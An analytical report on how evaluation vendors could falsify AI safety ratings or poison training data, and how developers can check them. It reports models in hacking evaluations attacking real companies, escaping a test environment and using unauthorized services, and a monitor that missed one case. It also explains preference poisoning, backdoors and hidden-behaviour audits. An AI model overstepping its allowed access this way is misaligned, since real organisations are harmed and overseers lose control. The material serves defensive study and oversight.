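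A false verdict does different work in training than in a win rate. In a test of two models, every flip widens the lead by two, whichever comparison the vendor chooses. In training, it matters which answer the false verdict rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows this for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each comparison adds a term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

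−log σ(oβd)

Here o is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the rater chose, d measures how far training has moved the model towards the first answer, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If an attacker flips o from +1 to −1, the gradient, which the training program uses to adjust the model, changes by β∇d, where ∇d is the gradient of d. In the simplified models that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) concentrates on, this change stays the same throughout training, so an attacker can add up the effects of possible flips in advance and choose a set that pushes the model in a particular direction. In other models, the change depends on what the model has learned so far, which makes planning harder.

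Reusing one corrupted evaluation as training data would probably not create a backdoor. Thirty-six flipped verdicts would make up less than 0.1% of a preference set as large as Rando and Tramèr's, well below the smallest share they found effective, and the flips would have no trigger in common. A vendor that favoured the same kind of answer in every evaluation could have more effect, for example by teaching a model to flatter users.

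The developer might not notice the poisoning, because it may check the reward model against more of the vendor's labels. Microsoft checked its reward model partly on a held-out portion of the training preferences and partly on new answers that its annotators had rated. Rando and Tramèr's figures show how a held-out portion can mislead. With 10% of the data poisoned, their reward model agreed with the honest labels on only 27% of requests containing the secret word. It therefore agreed with the attacker's flipped labels on about 73%, ties aside, which is how often a clean reward model agreed with honest labels. If 10% of the held-out labels were poisoned too, the corrupted reward model would score about 74% overall and look normal.

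Microsoft's system has some protection against a vendor's false preferences. On its safety prompts, a separate AI judge checks each answer against the policy, and an answer that breaks the policy gets the lowest possible reward, whatever score the reward model gives it. False preferences could still affect the model's style or how much it flatters users, but it would be hard to use them to teach the model to help with crimes unless the judge also made mistakes.

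Test questions can also poison training data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which a supplier controls only a test, and the developer has an AI model write new training examples based on the test's questions. Backdoors in the test survived the rewriting and still worked at least 90% of the time after the researchers removed new examples that were too similar to the originals.

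### Training that never sees the failure

Withholding a finding can affect training even though it adds no data. Vendors wrote some of the harmful prompts that Microsoft used for safety training, and the company also used its internal red team's findings in training during the model's development. For instance, testers found that a fictional setting could draw out self-harm content, so Microsoft built a set of such cases and used it for both training and testing. It reports that attacks in its highest-priority categories were about 22% less successful against the final candidate than before any fixes. The reduction was about 44% for jailbreaks and 20% for attacks involving mental health.

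If a compromised vendor hides a weakness, the developer may lose both the training examples that would have reduced it and an automated test for it. This partly fits the definition of poisoning, because someone has deliberately changed what the model learns. But leaving out examples can only preserve a weakness that the model already has or would have developed anyway. It cannot teach the model a behaviour that the attacker chooses.

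Withholding findings also works only if nobody else supplies similar examples. Microsoft collected harmful prompts from its own staff, automated attacks and vendors, and its testers kept finding the same six patterns independently in successive versions of the model. One tester who stayed silent would have made little difference to whether those patterns were found. A vendor hired for a language or a branch of science that nobody else tests could do more damage.

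### Is repeated selection a slow form of training?

Developers usually make more than one choice based on evaluations. When Microsoft combined three specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1, it tried different mixtures of training data and judged the results partly by human evaluation. Microsoft doesn't say how many rounds there were or who did the rating. If a compromised vendor scored every round of such a process, its influence would accumulate.

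*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) analyses a simple search in which a new program replaces the current one if it scores at least as well. Each round reveals one bit about the test, so T rounds reveal T bits. If a vendor instead chooses among k models in each of T rounds, the limit is T × log₂(k) bits. Twenty rounds with eight models each give 60 bits, enough to distinguish more than a billion billion possible histories.

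Repeatedly selecting models with a corrupted evaluation resembles breeding. A breeder never edits a gene, but after many generations the animals can be unlike any in the original herd. Suppose each round has eight models, and how much they flatter users follows a bell curve. The most flattering of the eight will, on average, be 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the evaluation picks that model every time, and the developer builds the next eight from it with just as much variation, ten rounds raise the average by about 14 standard deviations. No model in the first round would have come close to that. On this view, the vendor has trained the model on the developer's computers.

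Corrupting an evaluation differs from training when the attacker wants a backdoor. The vendor has nothing to select until a checkpoint happens to react to the attacker's secret phrase. This almost never happens, so more rounds of choosing among eight checkpoints would not help much. But poisoned documents can directly state how the model should react to the phrase. The vendor also can't decide how the models vary, because the developer does that when it changes the data or the settings.

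A developer is also unlikely to run hundreds of rounds of human evaluation, because they take time and money. It will usually run other tests alongside them, and a model that had moved 14 standard deviations towards flattery would be hard to miss. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) gives some further reassurance. Across 2,047 datasets, it examined how much a score rises when researchers pick the best of several candidates on the test itself. The part of the rise due to luck grew only logarithmically with the number of candidates, and in a dataset of typical size luck probably accounted for about 90% of the rise, so most winners were not much better than the models they beat. This is weaker evidence about a dishonest vendor, which can ignore the noise and choose the candidate that really is different.

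The comparison with training is therefore fair for traits that vary by degree, such as flattery or readiness to refuse, but misleading for a specific hidden behaviour.

### When one vendor supplies both the training data and the test

A vendor that sells a developer both training data and evaluations can make the model worse and then report that it has improved. Microsoft AI doesn't say whether Surge, which managed the raters for its side-by-side comparison, also supplied preference data for training.

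Honest raters can cause a milder version of the same problem. If the same pool of people supplies the training preferences and judges the result, the model learns their tastes and then scores well by matching them. The two sets of ratings will agree even if the developer's customers want something else.

Wu and colleagues tested a deliberate version with automated benchmarks. Their attacker adds a backdoor to the training data, along with a shortcut that reveals the answers to some questions. The test contains the same shortcut but no trace of the backdoor. A developer that trains on the data sees its model's score rise, and so has a reason to keep using the data.

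The researchers tried five arrangements, including this one, on three tasks with two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In all 30 combinations, the benchmark score went up and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts containing the trigger. Poisoned examples made up 2% to 10% of the data. One of the backdoors made a model refuse harmless questions about preventing self-harm or recovering from it. The researchers left out attackers whose data the developer uses only for evaluation, because no poison would reach the model.

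A vendor that sells human ratings wouldn't need a shortcut, since it could falsify the verdicts. But hiring a different firm to do the evaluation may not expose a backdoor. In another of the five arrangements, the attacker controlled only the training data and the test was genuine, yet the attacker still installed the backdoor and the score rose. Controlling the test helps a vendor most when an honest evaluator would probably notice the damage, such as a general loss of accuracy or a habit of flattery.

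## Have outside testers ever delivered false or corrupted results?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a vendor deliberately falsified its evaluation of a leading AI model, but a successful fraud would probably stay secret. The closest cases in AI are a serious but honest mistake by a testing firm, a theft of data from a vendor, and a red-team report that its sponsor never published. Outside AI, there is an alleged fraud in market research and a field experiment that measured false reporting by pollution auditors.

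### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular, the firm that tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, is based in Tel Aviv and has about 45 employees. It tells a model to carry out a cyberattack in a simulated environment and usually scores how effectively the model hacks its target, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and for those Irregular scores the techniques the model tries. Developers use the scores to judge how dangerous a model might be.

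Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August 2026, describes a test scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that no real company or website uses such a name, but this time they missed a little-known website. The model's instructions gave the addresses of the simulated targets, which were inside Irregular's own network. But the test machines were mistakenly connected to the public internet as well, so a model that searched for the company could find the real one and attack it.

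Four developers eventually disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests.

| Developer | First disclosure in 2026 | What its models did | How it found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations' systems, with a further incident disclosed later | Searched its own transcripts |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Broke into a website that shared the fictional target's name | Irregular told it on 29 July |
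| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a flaw in an unnamed outside service | Irregular told it |
| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies' systems | Irregular says it told the developers in late July |

The dates and details come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI, and Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. For Google, they come from Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) and Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

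None of these accounts suggests that Irregular falsified anything. OpenAI and Meta blamed a misconfiguration, and Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular that led it to tell its models they had no internet access. Anthropic also accepted that both companies could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully.

The incidents do show that a fault at one vendor can affect more than one developer. A person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that OpenAI's models had been going through the same evaluation as Anthropic's. If a dishonest employee had tampered with that evaluation, several developers could have received false results. If one of them had compared its model's score with a rival's, the two might have looked reassuringly consistent because the same tampering had affected both.

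### What Anthropic's search found, and what it missed

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In that separate incident, the models escaped from a test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found three incidents across six runs. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

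In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company whose name matched the fictional one. It extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

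Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 1,000 random runs in full, it would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For an even chance, it would have needed to read about 15,400. Random checks can show how often raters get ordinary labels wrong, but they are a poor way to find rare, serious events.

The runs were also long. According to Anthropic, each run in which Claude broke into real systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular says the trouble usually began hundreds of turns into a simulation. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations for a client and delivers the results within 48 to 72 hours, so nobody could read them all in time. Automatic alarms do not help much either, because almost everything the model does in a hacking test looks like an attack.

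Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious.

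The fault went unnoticed for about six months, although nobody was trying to hide it and Anthropic had the transcripts all along. A developer that received only scores from its vendor would have had no transcripts to search. A vendor that wanted to hide something could have deleted the relevant transcripts.

AISI caught a problem in its own tests much sooner. In an evaluation that started on 25 July, models from OpenAI and another developer used outside accounts and services that were not part of the exercise. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so it had more reason to watch the connection.

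### The same transcripts, read twice

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by its models. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed it.

Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation and now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, after editing the text to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on with the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were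 much more likely to recognise that the output came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task and that its behaviour was reckless.

An honest developer with the complete record published an account that understated the problem, then corrected it after further experiments. If a vendor had understated the problem in the same way on purpose, its client would have found that hard to prove.

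A developer that uses a program to search a vendor's transcripts could be misled in the same way. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made it seem that nothing real was at stake. Another set of monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

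### Did the fault change any results?

Irregular has not said whether the open internet connection affected any scores it delivered, and the developers' disclosures do not make this clear. The connection could have raised or lowered scores. A model with internet access can look up methods and download tools, which may make it seem more capable than it would in the isolated test the developer thought it was buying. But a model that attacks the wrong company instead of working on its task may score lower.

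A broken target would also lower a model's score. In the Opus 4.7 runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target before it turned to the real company. Anthropic has since used the incidents to create a test whose task can't be solved within the permitted area. If a setup error made some of Irregular's original challenges unsolvable, even a very capable model would have failed them and seemed less dangerous than it was.

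Break-ins alone were too rare to have changed an average score much. Irregular says they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That figure excludes runs in which a model used the internet without attacking anyone, or failed because it could not reach its target. None of the companies has said how many such runs there were.

The more important result was probably that models attacked real systems, which nobody reported at the time. Anthropic regularly runs these evaluations before releasing a model, and the transcripts showed the attacks, but Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had evidence of a serious failure in its files without knowing it, so it was in much the same position as a developer whose vendor had not reported the failure.

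### One issue or several?

Irregular says that the customers' disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario. This does not fit easily with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and that only one began with a company name that matched a real website. Irregular's description fits that incident well, but it does not explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The companies may mean different things by "scenario". They agree that the test machines should not have had internet access.

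In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised Irregular's claim, pointing out that several incidents can share a cause without being one incident. He also complained that an outside reader could not check anything in Irregular's post, which did not say how many incidents there were. In the report on its own tests, AISI named the models, counted the events and said when staff had detected them.

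Irregular also wrote in August that it had waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google had not yet done so. Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, although Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. Earlier in August, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that the firm had refused to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Irregular may have been keeping a client's information confidential, as testers' contracts often require. But for more than a month, the vendor's public account appeared complete while leaving out one of the largest developers.

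Google also interpreted its incidents more mildly than Anthropic eventually did. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real system, and in two others it used login details found in public repositories. According to Xinhua, Google said that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, and that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Google may be right, since its model may have behaved differently from Anthropic's, but the company has not published as detailed an analysis as Anthropic has.

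### Stolen data and a shelved report

Mercor supplies AI developers with doctors, lawyers and other specialists who write and grade material for their models. In March 2026, the company told the news site TechCrunch that it was one of thousands affected when attackers tampered with LiteLLM, widely used software that connects programs to AI models. A hacking group claimed to have taken data from Mercor. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with the firm while it investigated.

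The early public accounts describe copied data but do not report altered ratings or evaluation files. The breach is therefore evidence that outsiders can get into a vendor that several developers share, but not that they have corrupted an evaluation. Copying can still do harm, because someone who steals the prompts for a private test could train a model on them, and the model would then score well even if every rater was honest. An intruder who can copy files may also be able to change them, depending on the stolen account's permissions. Changing 36 verdicts would attract much less attention than downloading an entire database.

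In another case, the organisation that commissioned the testing kept the results from the public. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The participants attacked several systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. They also found weaknesses in the NIST framework they were using to classify the failures. Wired reported in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) that NIST finished a report on the exercise but did not publish it. People involved said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

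The testers did their job and the vendor was not compromised, but the case shows why it is hard to judge vendors by what becomes public. If a serious failure is missing from the published record, the testers may have missed it, suppressed it, or reported it to a client that kept it private.

### Invented survey answers

The closest known parallel to a vendor selling false ratings comes from market research. In April 2025, US prosecutors in New Hampshire announced an indictment of eight people connected with two survey companies, Op4G and Slice. Clients paid these companies to survey people who fit a particular description, such as members of a certain profession. Prosecutors allege that the defendants instead paid helpers to pose as genuine respondents, coached them to avoid detection, and billed clients about $10 million for the results. Prosecutors must still prove these accusations in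 court.

If the allegations are true, the companies, much like vendors of AI ratings, were selling large numbers of human judgements that the client cannot easily trace to individuals. The alleged motive was profit, since genuine respondents are expensive to find and a company can make more money by inventing them. That motive would not have required anyone to favour a particular answer.

An AI vendor with that motive might save money by filling its records with hurried or invented verdicts. Random verdicts would usually pull a win rate towards 50% and so understate the difference between two models. The cheapest fraud is more dangerous in a safety test, because raters who mark everything safe without reading it let any model pass. A vendor could therefore make a model look safer than it is even if the vendor doesn't care whether the developer releases it.

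The case does not show how common such fraud is among AI vendors. AI developers often give raters qualifying tests and compare their verdicts, and a survey client may do less checking. But survey companies also screen out unsuitable people, and the alleged scheme depended on coaching helpers to pass the screening questions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects outside testers comes from a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Industrial plants in the state had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

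The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, leaving the other 240 under the old one. They changed several things at once for the first group:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians went back to measure a random sample of the same pollutants again. These visits are called back-checks.
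- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at plants still under the old system to find out how honestly auditors reported there. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The back-checks put the real figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were bunched just below the limit, more tightly than genuine measurements would have been.

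Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the new one. The improvement therefore probably came from the changes to payments and checks, not from hiring more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those of plants under the old system, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. Honest audits led to these reductions because plants had reason to fear what the regulator would do with the results.

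The experiment is strong evidence that outside testers can routinely produce false results, and that changing their incentives can make this much less common. It does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A developer that copied only the random assignment might not get the same improvement.

The plants in the Gujarat system wanted a clean report to show the regulator, whether or not it was accurate. By contrast, an AI developer that buys a private evaluation to decide between two checkpoints usually wants accurate results and has no reason to reward a vendor for favorable ones. The two cases are more alike when the developer plans to show the result to customers or a government, or when the employee who hires the vendor will be judged by whether the model launches on time. Even an assessor whose payment does not depend on the result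 may worry about getting the next contract.

Pollution is also easier to check than human judgements. A technician can return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant, although emissions vary from day to day. Honest raters often disagree, so back-checks of ratings would need many more repeated judgements to distinguish dishonesty from differences in taste. They also could not reveal a red-team finding that the vendor never recorded.

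## How can a developer check what a vendor reports?

For safety ratings, the closest equivalent of the back-checks in Gujarat is blind re-rating, in which other raters judge a sample of the same responses without seeing the original ratings. Red-team reports need different checks.

### Rating the same responses again

In the earlier example, a vendor relabelled 11 of a model's 20 violations as safe. Its records therefore show nine violations and 1,991 safe responses, with the 11 false labels somewhere among the 1,991. If the developer picks m of those responses at random, and the second raters recognise every violation, its chance of finding at least one false label is about

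1 − (1 − m/1,991)¹¹

Re-rating 100 responses gives a 43% chance. For a 95% chance, the developer has to re-rate about 475, nearly a quarter of the test. If the second raters catch only 80% of violations, the developer has to re-rate about 590.

One more confirmed violation would change the decision, because it would be the tenth and the developer required fewer than ten. The vendor could stay further below that limit by relabelling 15 violations and reporting only five, but this would be easier to detect, since about 360 re-ratings would then give a 95% chance of finding a false label.

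Checking a large test requires re-rating a much smaller share of the responses. With 20,000 responses and 200 violations, the vendor has to relabel 101 violations. Re-rating about 580 responses, or 3% of the total, gives the developer a 95% chance of finding at least one of the relabeled violations.

However, one disagreement doesn't prove fraud. Suppose the second raters wrongly flag 1% of safe responses. In a sample of 475, they would flag about five safe responses along with two or three hidden violations, and the developer would need a third opinion to tell them apart. If the second raters disagreed with the vendor as often as Mishra and colleagues' two annotators disagreed with each other, the developer would have about 35 disputes to settle. An honest rater may have missed even a confirmed violation because they were tired or read the policy differently.

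Having the second raters also check the vendor's ratings of another model could help to distinguish leniency from corruption. In the example, they would overturn about seven "safe" labels on the client's model and about five on a model whose ratings nobody had falsified. But these numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Choosing which responses to re-rate helps more. A careful vendor relabels violations near the policy boundary, where it can defend the change, so the developer should look there. The developer could have an automated grader score all 1,991 responses, then re-rate the 200 that look most harmful. A random sample of 200 has a 69% chance of including at least one false label. If each false label has a 50% chance of being among the grader's 200, the developer can expect to find five or six and has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing them all.

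Honest raters also disagree most near the boundary, so false labels found there are weaker evidence of dishonesty. The developer still needs a random sample to estimate the overall violation rate. It should mix the nine reported violations and some responses from other models into what the second raters see. Otherwise they may guess that the vendor marked everything as safe, and either stop paying attention or start looking for faults.

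Blind re-rating is less effective for side-by-side comparisons because people's preferences vary so much. For example, the vendor that flipped 36 of 1,276 verdicts turned a tie into a lead of 674 to 602. Suppose the developer pays a second vendor to re-judge every comparison, and that two honest raters agree 70% of the time. On average, the second raters will reverse about 217 of the recorded wins and 181 of the recorded losses. The difference of 36 equals the number of flips, but a difference at least that large would occur about one time in 14 even if both vendors were honest.

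The developer gets a new result, which will probably be close to a tie. That should stop it from relying on the first result, even though it can't prove that anyone cheated.

### Hiding known violations among the ratings

A developer can learn more from fewer ratings if it already knows what some of them should be. Before sending the responses to the vendor, it adds some that its own experts agree are violations, perhaps from an earlier version of the model. It keeps secret which responses it added and removes them before calculating the violation rate.

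The vendor in the example hid 55% of the violations. If it can't tell which violations the developer added, it will hide about 55% of those too, and the chance that it hides none of five is under 2%. Honest raters also miss some violations, so the developer should add more than five. If the developer adds 40, an honest vendor whose raters catch 80% of violations would report about 32, while a vendor that hid 55% of those would report about 14.

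The result also gives the developer its own estimate of the vendor's sensitivity, here 14 out of 40. The developer can use that estimate to correct the violation rate without relying on the vendor's claims about accuracy.

The check fails if the vendor recognises the added responses, either because it has seen them before or because they read as if another model wrote them. It also fails if the added responses are all flagrant violations, since a vendor trying to avoid detection would relabel only mild ones. The most useful responses to add are mild violations that the experts still agree on, but a developer may struggle to find 40 of them.

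In side-by-side comparisons, the developer can add pairs in which one answer is clearly worse, but it needs more of them because the vendor has to flip only about one loss in 18. To have a 95% chance of catching a flip, the developer would need to add about 52 pairs that the client's model should lose, even if the vendor chose its flips at random.

### Planting failures for a red team to find

A developer can check a red team by planting known faults in a test model and seeing whether the testers report them. This can expose a vendor that withholds findings, but only if the developer knows how often an honest team would find the same faults.

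Researchers have studied this through auditing games, in which one group hides a fault in a model and another group looks for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for such games. Each is a copy of Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests.

They trained half the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which showed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, and ran each one through 50 scenarios to confirm that it showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did. A developer that plants failures needs a similar check, or it might blame a vendor for missing a fault that never appeared.

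The tester in these games was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many texts for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format.

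Human teams have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective in an earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. In the first phase, the team flagged all three clean models.

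An honest tester can therefore easily miss a planted failure. The table uses success rates from *AuditBench* to show how many planted failures in a row a vendor would have to miss before the chance of an honest team missing them all falls below 5%.

| Conditions | Success rate | Misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% | 12 |
| All models, chat interface only | 35.5% | 7 |
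| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 4 |
| Easiest group of models, best tool | 86.6% | 2 |

The calculation assumes that missing one fault doesn't make a team more likely to miss the next, which is doubtful if the faults are similar. The success rates are also a rough guide to how well human red teams would do. A team with several weeks might do better than a small AI model with a limited budget. But the agent had ten guesses, while a red team has to supply a conversation that reproduces the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arose less directly.

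The agent's success varied greatly with the type of fault. Using only the chat interface, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it also had results from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in only 37. It followed Petri's leads and questioned the models less itself. So an honest vendor that adopts a new tool might start missing faults it used to find.

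A developer could give a model with a planted fault to a team it trusts, perhaps its own, before sending the model to the vendor. If that team finds the fault nearly every time and the vendor doesn't report it, the developer has good reason to investigate. The developer should also send some models with no planted fault, to check whether the vendor reports problems in everything.

The check's main weakness is that a vendor can hide one kind of failure and report all the others. If a developer with 25 policy categories, like Microsoft, planted failures in five of them at random, and the vendor was hiding failures in only one, the chance that the developer had planted any in that category would be 20%. A developer with a particular suspicion can choose categories that test it. Otherwise, it should probably start with the failures that would do the most harm or that someone would pay the most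 to conceal.

Planted failures also have to look genuine. If a vendor tests six snapshots of a model and finds a failure in only one, it may suspect that the failure was planted and report it. The developer could plant the failure in all six, but then the vendor would never test the model the developer intends to release, and the extra training needed to plant the failure might change the model's behavior in other ways.

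### Comparing what two teams found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. They then make a second catch and see what share of it has marks. A developer can use the same method with two red teams that work separately:

estimated failures = (first team's findings × second team's findings) / findings in common

If the first team reports 30 findings, the second reports 20, and 10 appear in both reports, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. The two teams have found 40 different failures between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered. The table shows what happens if the first team hides some of its findings.

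| What the first team does | Its findings | Shared findings | Different failures reported | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 30 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Hides 5 that both teams found | 25 | 5 | 40 | 100 |
| Hides 10 that only it found | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Hides 10 at random | 20 | About 7 | About 33 | About 60 |

Hiding shared findings doesn't help the first team. The developer still learns of all 40 failures and also concludes that the model has many more. The first team also looks worse, because it appears to have caught only five of the second team's 20 findings.

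Hiding failures that only the first team found works much better. The developer then thinks about ten failures remain, when 30 do. The vendor doesn't know what the second team has found, so it can't be sure which findings to hide. But it can guess that the second team is least likely to have found the failures that took the most skill to find, and those may include the most dangerous ones.

If the vendor hides findings at random, the estimated total stays about right. The developer will not know that the vendor hid anything, since an honest but less thorough team would produce the same figures, but it will know to keep looking.

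The formula assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the first team found it. Real failures differ in difficulty, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 20 easy failures, each of which a team finds 90% of the time, and 80 hard ones, each of which it finds 10% of the time. Each team would find about 26 failures, and both would find about 17 of the same ones, giving an estimate of 40 when the model has 100. If the two teams specialised in different subjects, they would share few findings and the estimate would be too high.

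Chance also affects the estimate. Even if the assumption holds, two honest teams that find 30 and 20 of 60 failures could easily share as few as seven findings or as many as 13, which would put the estimate of the total anywhere from 46 to 86.

The developer also has to decide when two findings are the same. If both teams use a fictional setting to get advice on fraud, readers may disagree about whether that is one failure or two. A vendor that wanted to confuse the comparison could describe its findings vaguely so that they are hard to match. An estimate from one campaign is therefore a poor basis for accusing anyone, though the same gap on several models would be stronger evidence.

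### Keeping the records out of the vendor's hands

If the vendor's testers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can log every query and response, including any failure that the vendor withholds. An automated judge can then mark possible failures for a person to read and compare with the vendor's report. If it marked 5% of the scenarios in Microsoft's internal programme, one person could read those in about 18 hours, instead of nine weeks for the full set.

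A developer can also use the logs to find out what the testers didn't try. If a vendor reports that it tested a model in Amharic and found no problems, but the logs contain only three Amharic prompts, the result is weak evidence about how the model behaves in Amharic.

The automated judge may miss a failure, as Anthropic's first search of its transcripts did. A vendor can also avoid leaving a trace. For example, it could use an ordinary customer account to look for weaknesses in the previous version of the model, then avoid those subjects when it tests the new one.

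*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses audit trails that record who connected to a server, which files they opened and what they did. These records are meant to protect the developer's secrets from evaluators, but they could also help expose withheld findings. Some evaluators may reasonably object to such close monitoring, because a developer that sees every query could train its model to pass the test, or find out what an evaluator suspects before the evaluator has finished.

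For ratings, the developer should fix the list of prompts before the vendor has access to the model, so that the vendor can't try out prompts and drop those that draw harmful answers. If the developer sends 2,000 responses, it should get back 2,000 verdicts, including any that the vendor wants to discard.

The developer should also ask for each raw judgement, with the time and a code for the rater. Suppose two models are equally popular and a rater prefers the same one in all 20 comparisons. The chance that an honest rater would pick a given model every time is about one in a million. An overall win rate would hide this pattern, but it is obvious in the individual judgements.

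A dishonest vendor could invent the codes and times. The developer can prevent this by running the rating website itself, so verdicts go straight from the raters to its own servers. The vendor's managers could then no longer edit or discard verdicts, but they could still choose lenient raters or tell raters what to say.

If the vendor insists on using its own system, it can send the developer a cryptographic hash of each day's verdicts, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if even one verdict is changed. The vendor can keep the verdicts private until the test ends, but it cannot alter them after sending the hash without the developer noticing. The hash does not detect verdicts that were already false when the vendor computed it.

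Records can also show whether a test worked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who submit evaluations to include a log of at least one sample that a person or a leading model has completed. They must also run the evaluation on a leading model and read the logs for faults that might lower the model's score. A log of a completed sample would help expose a task made unsolvable by mistake or sabotage. But submitters choose which completed sample to include, so they could leave most of the other tasks broken.

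Stronger technical proof is possible for the automated parts of a test. Some processors have a secure enclave, a sealed area that can sign a statement of which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues suggest both as ways to give evaluators deeper access to a model without exposing its secrets. They think these tools probably must handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale, and note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

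When questioning and grading are both automated, such methods could in principle verify almost the whole test. With human ratings, they can prove that a certain model gave a certain response and that somebody using a rater's account marked it as safe, but not that the rater believed it was safe.

### A right to hear about faults later

A client may also need information after the contract ends. Irregular learned of the open internet connection in its tests only after delivering the results. An unsigned commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes three ways for contracts to prepare for this.

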